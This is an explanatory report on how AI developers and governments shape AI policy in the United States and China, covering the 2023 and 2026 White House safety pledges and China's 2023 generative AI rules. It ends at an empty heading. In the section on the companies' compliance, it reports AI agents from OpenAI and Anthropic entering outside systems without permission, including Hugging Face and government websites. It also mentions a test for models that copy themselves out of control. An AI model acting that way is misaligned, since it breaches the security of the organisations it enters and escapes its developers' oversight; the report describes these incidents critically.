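# AI developers and the state in the United States and China: who shapes AI policy, and whether international forums can bridge the difference

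## Who makes AI policy in the United States and China

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations, government orders and public spending that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The United States and China are home to the leading developers of advanced AI models, but the two countries make policy through very different institutions. American developers testify before lawmakers, fund election campaigns and sue the government. The Communist Party directs China's government and controls the channels through which Chinese developers advise it. In the autumn of 2026, for example, the heads of leading American AI companies publicly asked governments to restrain the technology they were building, while China responded through its ministries.

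### The United States

The US Constitution divides the power to make rules among the branches of the federal government, and between the federal government and the fifty states. Congress writes the statutes, the president signs or vetoes them and directs the agencies that carry them out, and the courts can strike down a statute or an agency's decision when someone it harms sues. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states. The lawyer Jason Jia-Xi Wu points out in *Techno-Federalism* (2025) that contracts, property, company law, liability for accidents and professional licensing all belong to the states. All of these bear on AI. Congress can override state law on subjects within its own powers, which lawyers call preemption, but it cannot order a state to run a federal programme.

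Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so presidents have set AI policy through executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies that the next president can revoke immediately. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 covered security risks, unfair competition and disinformation, among other things. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025 and issued another that made American leadership in AI the stated priority.

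The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier AI (today's most capable general-purpose models) than any other part of the US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 guide to US and Chinese agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models, but the office cannot license a model or stop its release.

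Companies can approach all these decision-makers. Congressional committees invite executives to testify, which puts a company's view on the public record. Lobbyists meet legislators and officials in private, though federal law requires them to register and report what they spend. Corporations may not give money to federal candidates, but since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling they may spend without limit on political advertising that they do not coordinate with a candidate. They usually do this through super PACs. A company can sue if an agency decides against it. It can also argue its case in the newspapers, and the First Amendment bars the government from punishing it for doing so.

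Staff also move between the companies and the government, with mixed results. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed Burns out four days later for having worked at Anthropic.

State governments get less attention than the federal government and may be easier to lobby. Wu's best example is Workday, a California company that sells software for hiring, payroll and other personnel work. Workday wrote a model bill on AI tools that make decisions about employees, and a draft circulated among California lawmakers in March 2024. Bills introduced in California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington state contain verbatim wording from the model. Workday's executives also lead working groups in which lawmakers from several states coordinate their AI bills.

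### China

China also has a legislature, a cabinet and courts, but the Communist Party leads all of them, and the whole system is usually called the "party-state". The party's top leaders, the Politburo Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, set strategy. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that strategy into plans and targets, such as its 2017 plan to put China at the forefront of AI by 2030. Ministries write the detailed rules, and provinces and cities carry them out with more freedom than outsiders tend to expect.

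Asia Society divides the work among the main civilian agencies roughly like this:

| Agency | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data; runs the filing system, under which a public generative AI service passes a security assessment and registers |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards |
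| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and innovation strategy |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Speaks for China in international talks on AI |

The police, the intelligence service and the army have their own interests in the technology. Party commissions sit above the ministries and tie them to the leadership. The CAC answers to a commission on which Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, holds a position. Zhuang Rongwen, director of the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, so the official who clears chatbots for release also helps to run the censorship system. No agency both specialises in the dangers of frontier models and has authority over the whole field. The foreign ministry, which foreigners deal with, has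 neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the others.

The party also has a presence inside the companies. Company law requires firms to accommodate party organisations, and Wu reports that more than 92 percent of large companies had a party cell by 2023. In some companies, a state shareholder holds a "golden share", a stake of around one percent that carries special rights such as a veto over major investments or senior appointments. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe how a fund under the CAC has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Companies can sue government agencies over their decisions, but they have little chance of winning because the courts are not independent of the party and local governments control judges' salaries and appointments.

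Chinese ministries consult companies and specialists while drafting policy, mostly in closed meetings, and often publish a draft for comment, as the CAC did with its 2023 rules for generative AI. Companies also sit on the committees that write technical standards. SenseTime, a facial-recognition firm, represents its branch of the industry in the national AI standards body, where iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei also have seats. Founders are members of the National People's Congress and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which both meet each spring. The Congress is formally the highest legislature but in practice approves what the leadership brings to it, and the Conference only advises. As a member of the Congress, Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than fifty proposals, on subjects from the digital economy to the development of the region around Hong Kong.

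Researchers at state-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, give officials technical advice that the ministries cannot produce themselves. Three groups of legal scholars have written complete draft AI laws in the hope that legislators will borrow from them, a route to influence that a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) thinks Western coverage overlooks. The drafts go well beyond what the ministries have settled. One would make a company that retaliates against a whistleblower pay at least twelve months' wages.

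### Access, influence and authority

Press accounts of AI policy often confuse access, influence and authority. Access means being heard by policymakers, influence means changing what they decide, and authority is the legal power to decide. A chief executive who testifies before the Senate has access but may have no influence. Asia Society argues that in both the United States and China, the people who best understand how to test frontier models often lack authority, while the officials with authority lack the skill to test them. It calls this the expertise-authority gap.

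Influence is the hardest of the three to establish, because officials may already have planned to do what a company wanted. The best evidence is a change between the draft and final text of a rule that matches a company's request in enough detail that officials are unlikely to have thought of it themselves. The Workday case easily meets the standard for matching text, since whole phrases in the bill match what the company asked for, but an introduced bill is still some way from being law.

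The Chinese examples are less clear. In March 2022 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat in the Consultative Conference to ask for policies that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars. That August Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to license fully driverless taxis, and the permits went to Baidu. Cheng and Lim treat Li's proposals as a case of a company shaping its own rules. They may be right, but they show no link between the proposals and the permits. Wuhan's officials also had their own motive, because the party promotes local officials partly for their results on national priorities, which include AI.

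Drone delivery is a better example of a company influencing Chinese policy. In 2017 the province of Shaanxi let the retailer JD.com test drone deliveries across its territory, before any national approval. In 2018 the national aviation regulator named JD.com the lead company in an official pilot there, adopting a practice that the company and a friendly provincial government had already started. The privacy law of 2021 is an intermediate case. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor, led an expert draft in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process, and the final law resembles his team's draft in some respects. This shows that experts can influence policy, but it isn't evidence that companies do.

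Finding no evidence of corporate influence also means less in China than in the United States. American lobbying leaves registrations, spending reports, hearing transcripts and court filings. A closed meeting at a Chinese ministry leaves no public record, so a company may have won a change that outsiders cannot trace. Some of the available evidence is indirect. Cheng and Lim cite a study of Chinese firms between 2007 and 2018, covering 6,541 firm-years, which found that companies spent more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader took office. That is good evidence that firms buy access, but it does not show what they got for the money.

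Companies' influence can lead to regulatory capture, the economists' term for rules that come to serve the firms they regulate, for instance by imposing costs on smaller competitors. The Workday bills raise this suspicion because they follow an approach that makes a company assess the risks of its AI systems without dictating how it uses them, and Wu observes that businesses can often satisfy such a requirement without changing anything that matters. But a company's support for a rule does not prove capture, since a rule can both suit a large firm and protect the public. To judge that, one has to look at who bears the rule's costs and who avoids them. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, an essay from a European economics foundation, argues that states are now also capturing firms whose technology they cannot do without, citing the US government's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026.

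This suggests four questions to ask of any AI measure in either country: who proposed it, who could have blocked it, what changes developers obtained, and what consequences those who disagreed faced. The second identifies who has authority, and the third shows how much influence developers have. The fourth matters because praise from a company that would suffer for dissenting is very weak evidence of what it thinks. In the case of the Shaanxi drones, JD.com and the province pushed the idea, the aviation regulator could have stopped it, and JD.com gained national status for a local experiment. The fourth question has no answer in this case because the company and officials wanted the same thing.

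### Three accounts of the difference

In the best-known description of the contrast, an excerpt from *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) calls the American model of technology regulation market-driven and the Chinese model state-driven. American policymakers trust companies to innovate, prize free speech, and expect the government to step in mainly for national security. The Chinese government uses technology to build economic power and tighten the party's hold, and private companies carry out much of the surveillance and censorship. In return, the government regulated these companies lightly for years, until the leadership decided that the largest had grown too powerful and used antitrust laws against Alibaba and Tencent. The labels describe what each government favors when it has to choose. Bradford acknowledges that markets do not always prevail in the United States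 and that the Chinese state "does not control everything".

Wu thinks this kind of contrast obscures the role of companies. Under what Wu calls "techno-federalism", industry in both countries acts as a third regulator beside the central and local governments. Companies lobby, write model laws and norms for governments to adopt, and play one jurisdiction off against another. The American Bankers Association did the last of these in August 2024, when it and 21 state associations asked the Treasury to declare that federal banking law overrides state AI laws. In China, companies play off cities and provinces that compete for investment.

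This argument is well documented for the United States but weaker for China. Wu cites two copyright rulings on AI-generated material. A Shenzhen court gave the rights to Tencent, the local giant, while a Beijing court later gave them to the software's user rather than its developer. Wu reads the conflict as a sign of how exposed such rulings are to local favouritism. But Tencent had both built the program and used it, so the two decisions may not conflict much. More importantly for the question of authority, Wu concedes that Chinese leaders can review, suspend, amend or spread any local experiment, and that they have lacked "the capacity, not the authority" to control local governments. An American state, by contrast, holds its powers under the Constitution, and Washington needs a valid federal law to displace an AI law that the state passes within those powers.

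Cheng and Lim go further on China, concluding that its AI governance is "subtle and collaborative" and need not be autocratic. They found that the state owned an average of 6.17 percent of the fifteen private and part-private companies that the government has named "AI National Champions", and that ten had no state equity. Local governments, they argue, steer AI companies more with money than by command. Shenzhen, for example, sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year (about 69 million dollars) for research and the training of AI models. Even as a customer, the state is less closely tied to AI companies than people assume. When the facial-recognition company Yitu supplied a railway police bureau, the contract required it to hand over the custom source code and delete the data, so Yitu could not lawfully reuse police data in its commercial products.

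Cheng and Lim's evidence contradicts the view that Chinese AI companies are branches of the government, but it gives weaker support for calling the relationship "collaborative". Much of the influence they document runs from the state to the firm. The party secretary of a state investment company sits on the strategy committee of the insurer Ping An, for example, and companies adjust their plans to political expectations before anyone gives an order. This is still a form of state authority, arguably a very effective one. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that their method relies largely on public documents and cannot rule out private arrangements. Most of their examples also come from drones, driverless cars and cameras, where companies and officials both wanted faster growth. Chatbots are a harder test of collaboration because they can produce text that the party forbids.

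Bradford's label for the United States now fits less well than her label for China. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) finds that the Trump administration is shielding data-centre construction from financial risk, opening foreign markets to American AI and buying stakes in companies along the supply chain. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations describes the government as an activist investor and deal broker with more leverage than its small shareholdings would suggest. *Trump is Taking a Page Out of China's Sovereign AI Playbook* (Ma, 2026) argues that the two countries are converging on a model in which governments participate directly in the AI economy.

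That looks right for money and ownership, but ownership is a poor guide to authority, as the small Chinese shareholdings show. In a separate article, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) trace each country's technology strategy to its constitutional powers, its legal institutions and the relations between government and industry. The first two have changed much less than the shareholdings. An American company under pressure from the White House can still turn to a judge, Congress or a sympathetic state legislature, none of which needs the president's permission to help. A Chinese company can look for a more sympathetic ministry or city government, but the same party leads those too.

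## The AI companies' pledges at the White House, 2023 and 2026

Leading American AI companies have twice signed lists of safety promises at the White House, first under Joe Biden in July 2023 and again under Donald Trump in September 2026. Both lists are voluntary commitments, public pledges that carry no legal penalty if broken. In between, Biden made part of the first list a legal duty, and Trump cancelled that duty less than fifteen months later.

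### Altman's proposal and the Senate hearings

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write, and Altman proposed three. A new federal agency would license work on any AI system above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to meet safety standards, which might include a test of whether a model can copy itself out of its makers' control. Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards.

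A licence requirement would have given the government the authority to stop a model, an authority still lacking at CAISI, the office that now tests frontier models. It might also have suited OpenAI, since a large company can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer. Altman tried to address that concern by asking senators to spare smaller companies, open-source models and researchers. The industry was divided on licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, wanted "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

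The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing body in their outline for a bill that September, but Congress never created one. Altman later became less supportive of the idea too. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be disastrous.

Altman's appearance opened six hearings called "Oversight of AI", which ran until September 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six, which included about fifteen hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped statements into themes and wrote memos on what the speakers took for granted. Three assumptions recurred in the industry's testimony, and senators took them up.

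The first assumption was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. The second was that nobody can stop the technology. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both spoke of a genie that was out of its bottle, and Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies advance the country's values and must stay ahead of its rivals. Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, cited Bradford's contrast between market-driven and state-driven regulation when he warned senators not to copy China.

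Leach argues that these beliefs ruled out stricter policies before anyone had drafted a law. The lost caveat about cancer is good evidence that senators absorbed what executives told them and made it stronger. The rest of the case is weaker, because Leach does not count how often each assumption came up, and senators may have held all three before the hearings began. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, but the study's appendix lists 21 people, eight classed as industry and three as partly industry.

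The larger problem is Leach's conclusion that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI development or limit the companies' power. A licence that an agency can revoke could do both. Altman proposed one at the first of these hearings, and Blumenthal adopted the idea. Congress may have failed to act for reasons that had little to do with its members' beliefs about AI.

### The promises of July 2023

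On 21 July 2023, without waiting for Congress, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The news report *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* describes the September agreement as the second of its kind that the administration had negotiated with developers. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

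The companies made eight promises. Before releasing a new model, they would have their own staff and outside experts attack it to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They would encourage outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model could do and where it failed. They also promised to study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

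The text placed few limits on the companies. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover products already on sale. Some described what the leading companies were already doing. OpenAI, for instance, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 and published an account of the results that March. Without the drafts, it's hard to tell whether the companies persuaded the White House to ask for less or whether officials wrote up existing good practice and asked everyone to follow it. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

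### Biden's order and what outlived it

Some of the pledges became compulsory within months. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of its red-team tests and its protection of the model's weights. No publicly known model had used that much computing at the time.

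The order thus drew mainly on the promises about testing, security and sharing information with the government. Its provisions on the others were weaker. Biden asked officials only for guidance on marking AI-generated content, and the reporting rule required companies to give their test results to the government but not to publish anything. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office.

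Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office, as CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster, notes in a report on a later Trump order. This also ended the duty to report. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House says the president removed "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

The voluntary arrangements lasted longer. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, became CAISI in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their models in August 2024, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of theirs, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The eight promises also remained in effect, at least formally, because the companies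 had made them and Trump had no need to revoke them.

In June 2026 Trump moved part of the way back towards Biden's policy. Worried by the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, he signed an order inviting developers to let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, noted that this scheme is voluntary, whereas sharing was mandatory under Biden, but found safety advocates pleased that the White House now recognised the danger at all.

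An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, a bulletin from the National Association of Manufacturers. The cut to 30 days would show a company's influence only if a company had asked for it, and the best-documented sceptic, David Sacks, was inside the government. Sacks is a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI. CGTN reports that White House staff had wrongly believed he supported the order. The week before the signing, he wrote that "unnecessary regulation" was the biggest threat to American innovation.

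### Whether the companies kept their word

The most systematic check on the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They scored what all sixteen companies had disclosed against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

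These scores measure what companies disclose, which is not quite the same as what they do. A company might guard its weights well and not say how, partly for security reasons. But a company that had done nothing would probably also stay silent, and the 2023 text gave outsiders no way to distinguish the two. The study recommends that companies making such promises publish how they meet them.

A few failures are easier to see. Google had promised a safety report for each significant new release, but it published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Google called the first version experimental, and nobody has the job of deciding whether an experimental version counts as a "release" under the pledge.

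OpenAI's record in 2026 looks worse than its high score suggests. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* account in which OpenAI employees warned managers that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers told them that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in July, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another agent had entered the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August, told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and then left the case off its published list of incidents. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to share information about risks with governments.

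### The accord of 29 September 2026

These incidents were the background to the second pledge. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

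On 29 September some twenty executives and investors had lunch with Trump at the White House. Afterwards Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", whose title uses his preferred name for AI in general. He signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Altman was giving the keynote speech at an OpenAI conference that day.

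The accord fills one page, with the signatures on another. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
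2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed to them regardless.

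No public authority receives the auditors' reports, a point made most forcefully by Görgen, a critic of the accord. Zuckerberg's description of the arrangement supports this, since he told reporters that each board would independently review the reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* confirms that the White House did not announce any means of enforcement. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be. Trump also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not name its members, set a timetable or specify its powers.

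The design resembles a financial audit, in which independent directors also oversee an outside auditor. But American law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and a public board inspects the auditors. Neither safeguard appears in news coverage of the accord. Some of the directors may also not be independent. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who would receive a critical report.

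### The arguments over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He argued for leaving the work to companies partly on the grounds that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with anyone who used the models for harm. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him describing the document itself as "a form of protection".

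Supporters can add that Congress was not about to offer anything better. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". A page of promises is also easier to revise than a statute. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. That claim has some merit, since Musk, Brockman and Amodei disagree about a great deal and the accord at least commits all three of their companies to outside audits.

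Critics reply that the accord trusts the companies whose failures prompted it. Görgen says it hands authority to laboratories that had not contained their own systems, and notes that OpenAI employees had identified Brockman as the executive responsible for day-to-day security decisions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek's commentary questions whether morality can regulate corporate boardrooms at all. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

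The practical argument for self-policing is weak, since CAISI already tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation. Liability is harder to dismiss as an alternative because it needs no new agency. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over Hugging Face under a California anti-hacking law. Broken promises can also have legal consequences, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. But Duball points out that Trump left the commission off the list of agencies that would respond to problems.

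The critics are less fair to the design of the four layers. According to the employees, staff at OpenAI raised a concern and managers overrode it to meet a deadline. A team that reports directly to independent directors is a sensible remedy for that. But OpenAI had already set up a board committee on safety and security in 2024, with the power to delay releases, and the intrusions still happened, so the lack of a committee can't fully explain them.

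### The two pledges compared

The second pledge is more specific about how a company should organise its safety work. It is narrower in almost every other way.

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mostly those more powerful than the best then available | Frontier models in training and in use |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release, by staff and outside experts | Continuous monitoring by internal controls, with a second team to check them |
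| Outside scrutiny | Experts help to test the model | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Information for governments | Companies share information about risks | No duty to report to any authority |
| Information for the public | Reports on major new models | No such promise in news accounts of the text |
| Security | Protection of model weights; rewards or other channels for reporting flaws | Models should not enter other systems in unintended ways |
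| AI-generated content, bias, privacy | Marking of sound and images; research on harms | No such promise in news accounts of the text |
| Later laws | Promises last until similar regulations take effect | Companies may eventually see the measures become law |
| Penalty | None | None |

The biggest gain in 2026 is the independent audit, the third of Altman's proposals from May 2023, though he had also wanted a licensing agency. The biggest step back is in disclosure, since a company could comply fully with the accord while the public and the government learned nothing about its models. That would have breached the 2023 promises, which nobody appears to have formally withdrawn. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, count six signatory companies, against sixteen for the earlier list. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026, although Microsoft's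 chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch.

Biden's officials negotiated the first pledge with the companies. It is less clear who proposed the measures in the second. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" the pledge. Görgen traces it to the industry, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to plan their own standards body, and that Altman had told employees they would have to build it without the government. Both accounts could be true, since a president can press companies to promise what they already intend to do.

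Any company could have declined to sign either pledge, and the White House could not have forced it to sign. Congress could have replaced either pledge with a statute but was too divided. In October 2023, Biden bypassed Congress with an executive order. It was the only measure in this history that bound the companies, but the next president could revoke it without Congress.

The drafts of the two pledges are not public, so it is hard to tell what the developers got changed. The outcome suits them because they choose their auditors and keep the findings, and some would otherwise have faced binding rules. But the developers did not all want the same thing. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though that settled the matter, while Amodei, who had publicly called for a slowdown that month, wanted legislation.

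There is no sign that the White House punished any company for staying off either list. Even companies that signed could disagree openly, though Amodei was already a favourite target of Trump's supporters and Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year. After signing the accord, Amodei told reporters at the White House that it was only "a start". He had dined alone with Trump two days before the lunch, and the next day had taken suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

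## China's 2023 rules for generative AI

China's first binding rules for chatbots such as ChatGPT, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had published a much stricter draft that April and taken comments until 10 May. Six days later, Sam Altman proposed licensing to the US Senate. Congress never created a licence, but China ended up with something close to one, although its main purpose is to control what chatbots tell the public about politics.

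### How the CAC makes rules

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the provisions of China's finished AI rules back to their origins. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a new technology or a scandal creates a problem. Second, Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology shape how officials understand it. Third, scholars, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Fourth, the ministries turn some of those ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

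Sheehan found little sign in AI regulation, at least up to 2023, that Xi decides everything, as many outsiders assume he does. State media had not described Xi as directing the rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of his known interventions, such as the pandemic lockdowns. Xi sets the general direction, and no ministry will contradict his stated wishes, but officials and experts work out the details.

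The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began with the Communist Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose which stories people saw. In 2020, a magazine article showed how delivery companies' algorithms were endangering riders, and the public outcry led the CAC to add protections for those workers (Sheehan, 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). The rules also created the algorithm registry, a government database of how companies train and use their algorithms.

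Tencent influenced the next set of rules, which covered deepfakes. It promoted the term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", which Sheehan calls "politically radioactive", and the CAC used Tencent's term in the rules' title. Few people in China had used the term before, so its adoption is unusually clear evidence of corporate influence. The new name did not exempt Tencent from the requirements that companies label synthetic content, register users under their real names and file their algorithms.

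The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules already covered computer-generated text, but officials decided they were not enough. Labelling helps people recognise a fake video, for instance, but does little to stop a chatbot from giving a forbidden answer. The CAC had drafted new rules within five months.

### What changed between April and July

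The draft has 21 articles in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), a translation by a Stanford University project. The final version has 24 in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
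|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers services to the public; no express exemption for research or internal use | Exempts organisations that "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public" |
| Output | "shall be true and accurate" | Companies take measures "to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content" |
| Training data | Companies must "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Companies take "effective measures to increase the quality of training data" |
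| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent repeats by retraining or similar methods "within three months" | Stop and remove it "promptly", correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment and filing | All services, before they open to the public | Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
| Users' identity | Users must give "real identity information" | No such article |
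| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No express ban |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination of service, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of service |
| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |

The most important change concerned accuracy. No company could have guaranteed that everything its chatbot wrote was true, because companies train language models on text from millions of websites, much of it wrong, and the models sometimes invent facts even when the data is sound. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by the legal researchers Sun and Zeng, describes the revision as a move from judging results to judging conduct. A company now has to show that it took effective steps to improve accuracy, and a false answer is not in itself a violation.

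The three-month deadline would also have burdened developers. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that companies would have had to keep retraining models outside their normal development cycles, including old models they still supported, and that this would have been especially hard for developers of open-source models. The July text still lists retraining as a remedy but sets no deadline.

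Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. On the day of publication, Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, described the exemption for services not offered to the public as a significant limit on the rules. The usual English translation supports that view, since it has the draft covering the "research, development, and use" of generative AI as well as public services. But Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that this translation is misleading and that the Chinese draft applied only to those who developed or used the technology to serve the public. If they are right, the rules never covered a laboratory that kept its model to itself.

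An explicit exemption was still useful because Sun and Zeng had asked whether the draft covered a model that a single company licensed for its own staff. The final text makes clear that the rules don't cover this. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) say in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the clause eased the worries of many businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally.

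The fines matter less than the table suggests, because both versions let officials suspend a service, which is a much greater threat to a company. The draft's maximum fine was about 14,000 dollars, a negligible amount for Baidu, and it applied only where other laws had no penalty. Both versions refer violations first to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

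Jia and Wang concluded that users could now technically stay anonymous. That seems doubtful, since the deep synthesis rules were still in force and required users of services that generate text to register under their real names.

The July text was stricter than the draft in a few places. It made users as well as companies responsible for following the content rules, and it required companies to report illegal content to the authorities. It also allowed the CAC to have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules. The draft's main political requirements barely changed. Chatbots must still uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and not produce anything that incites people to subvert the state or harms national unity.

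### Who asked for the changes

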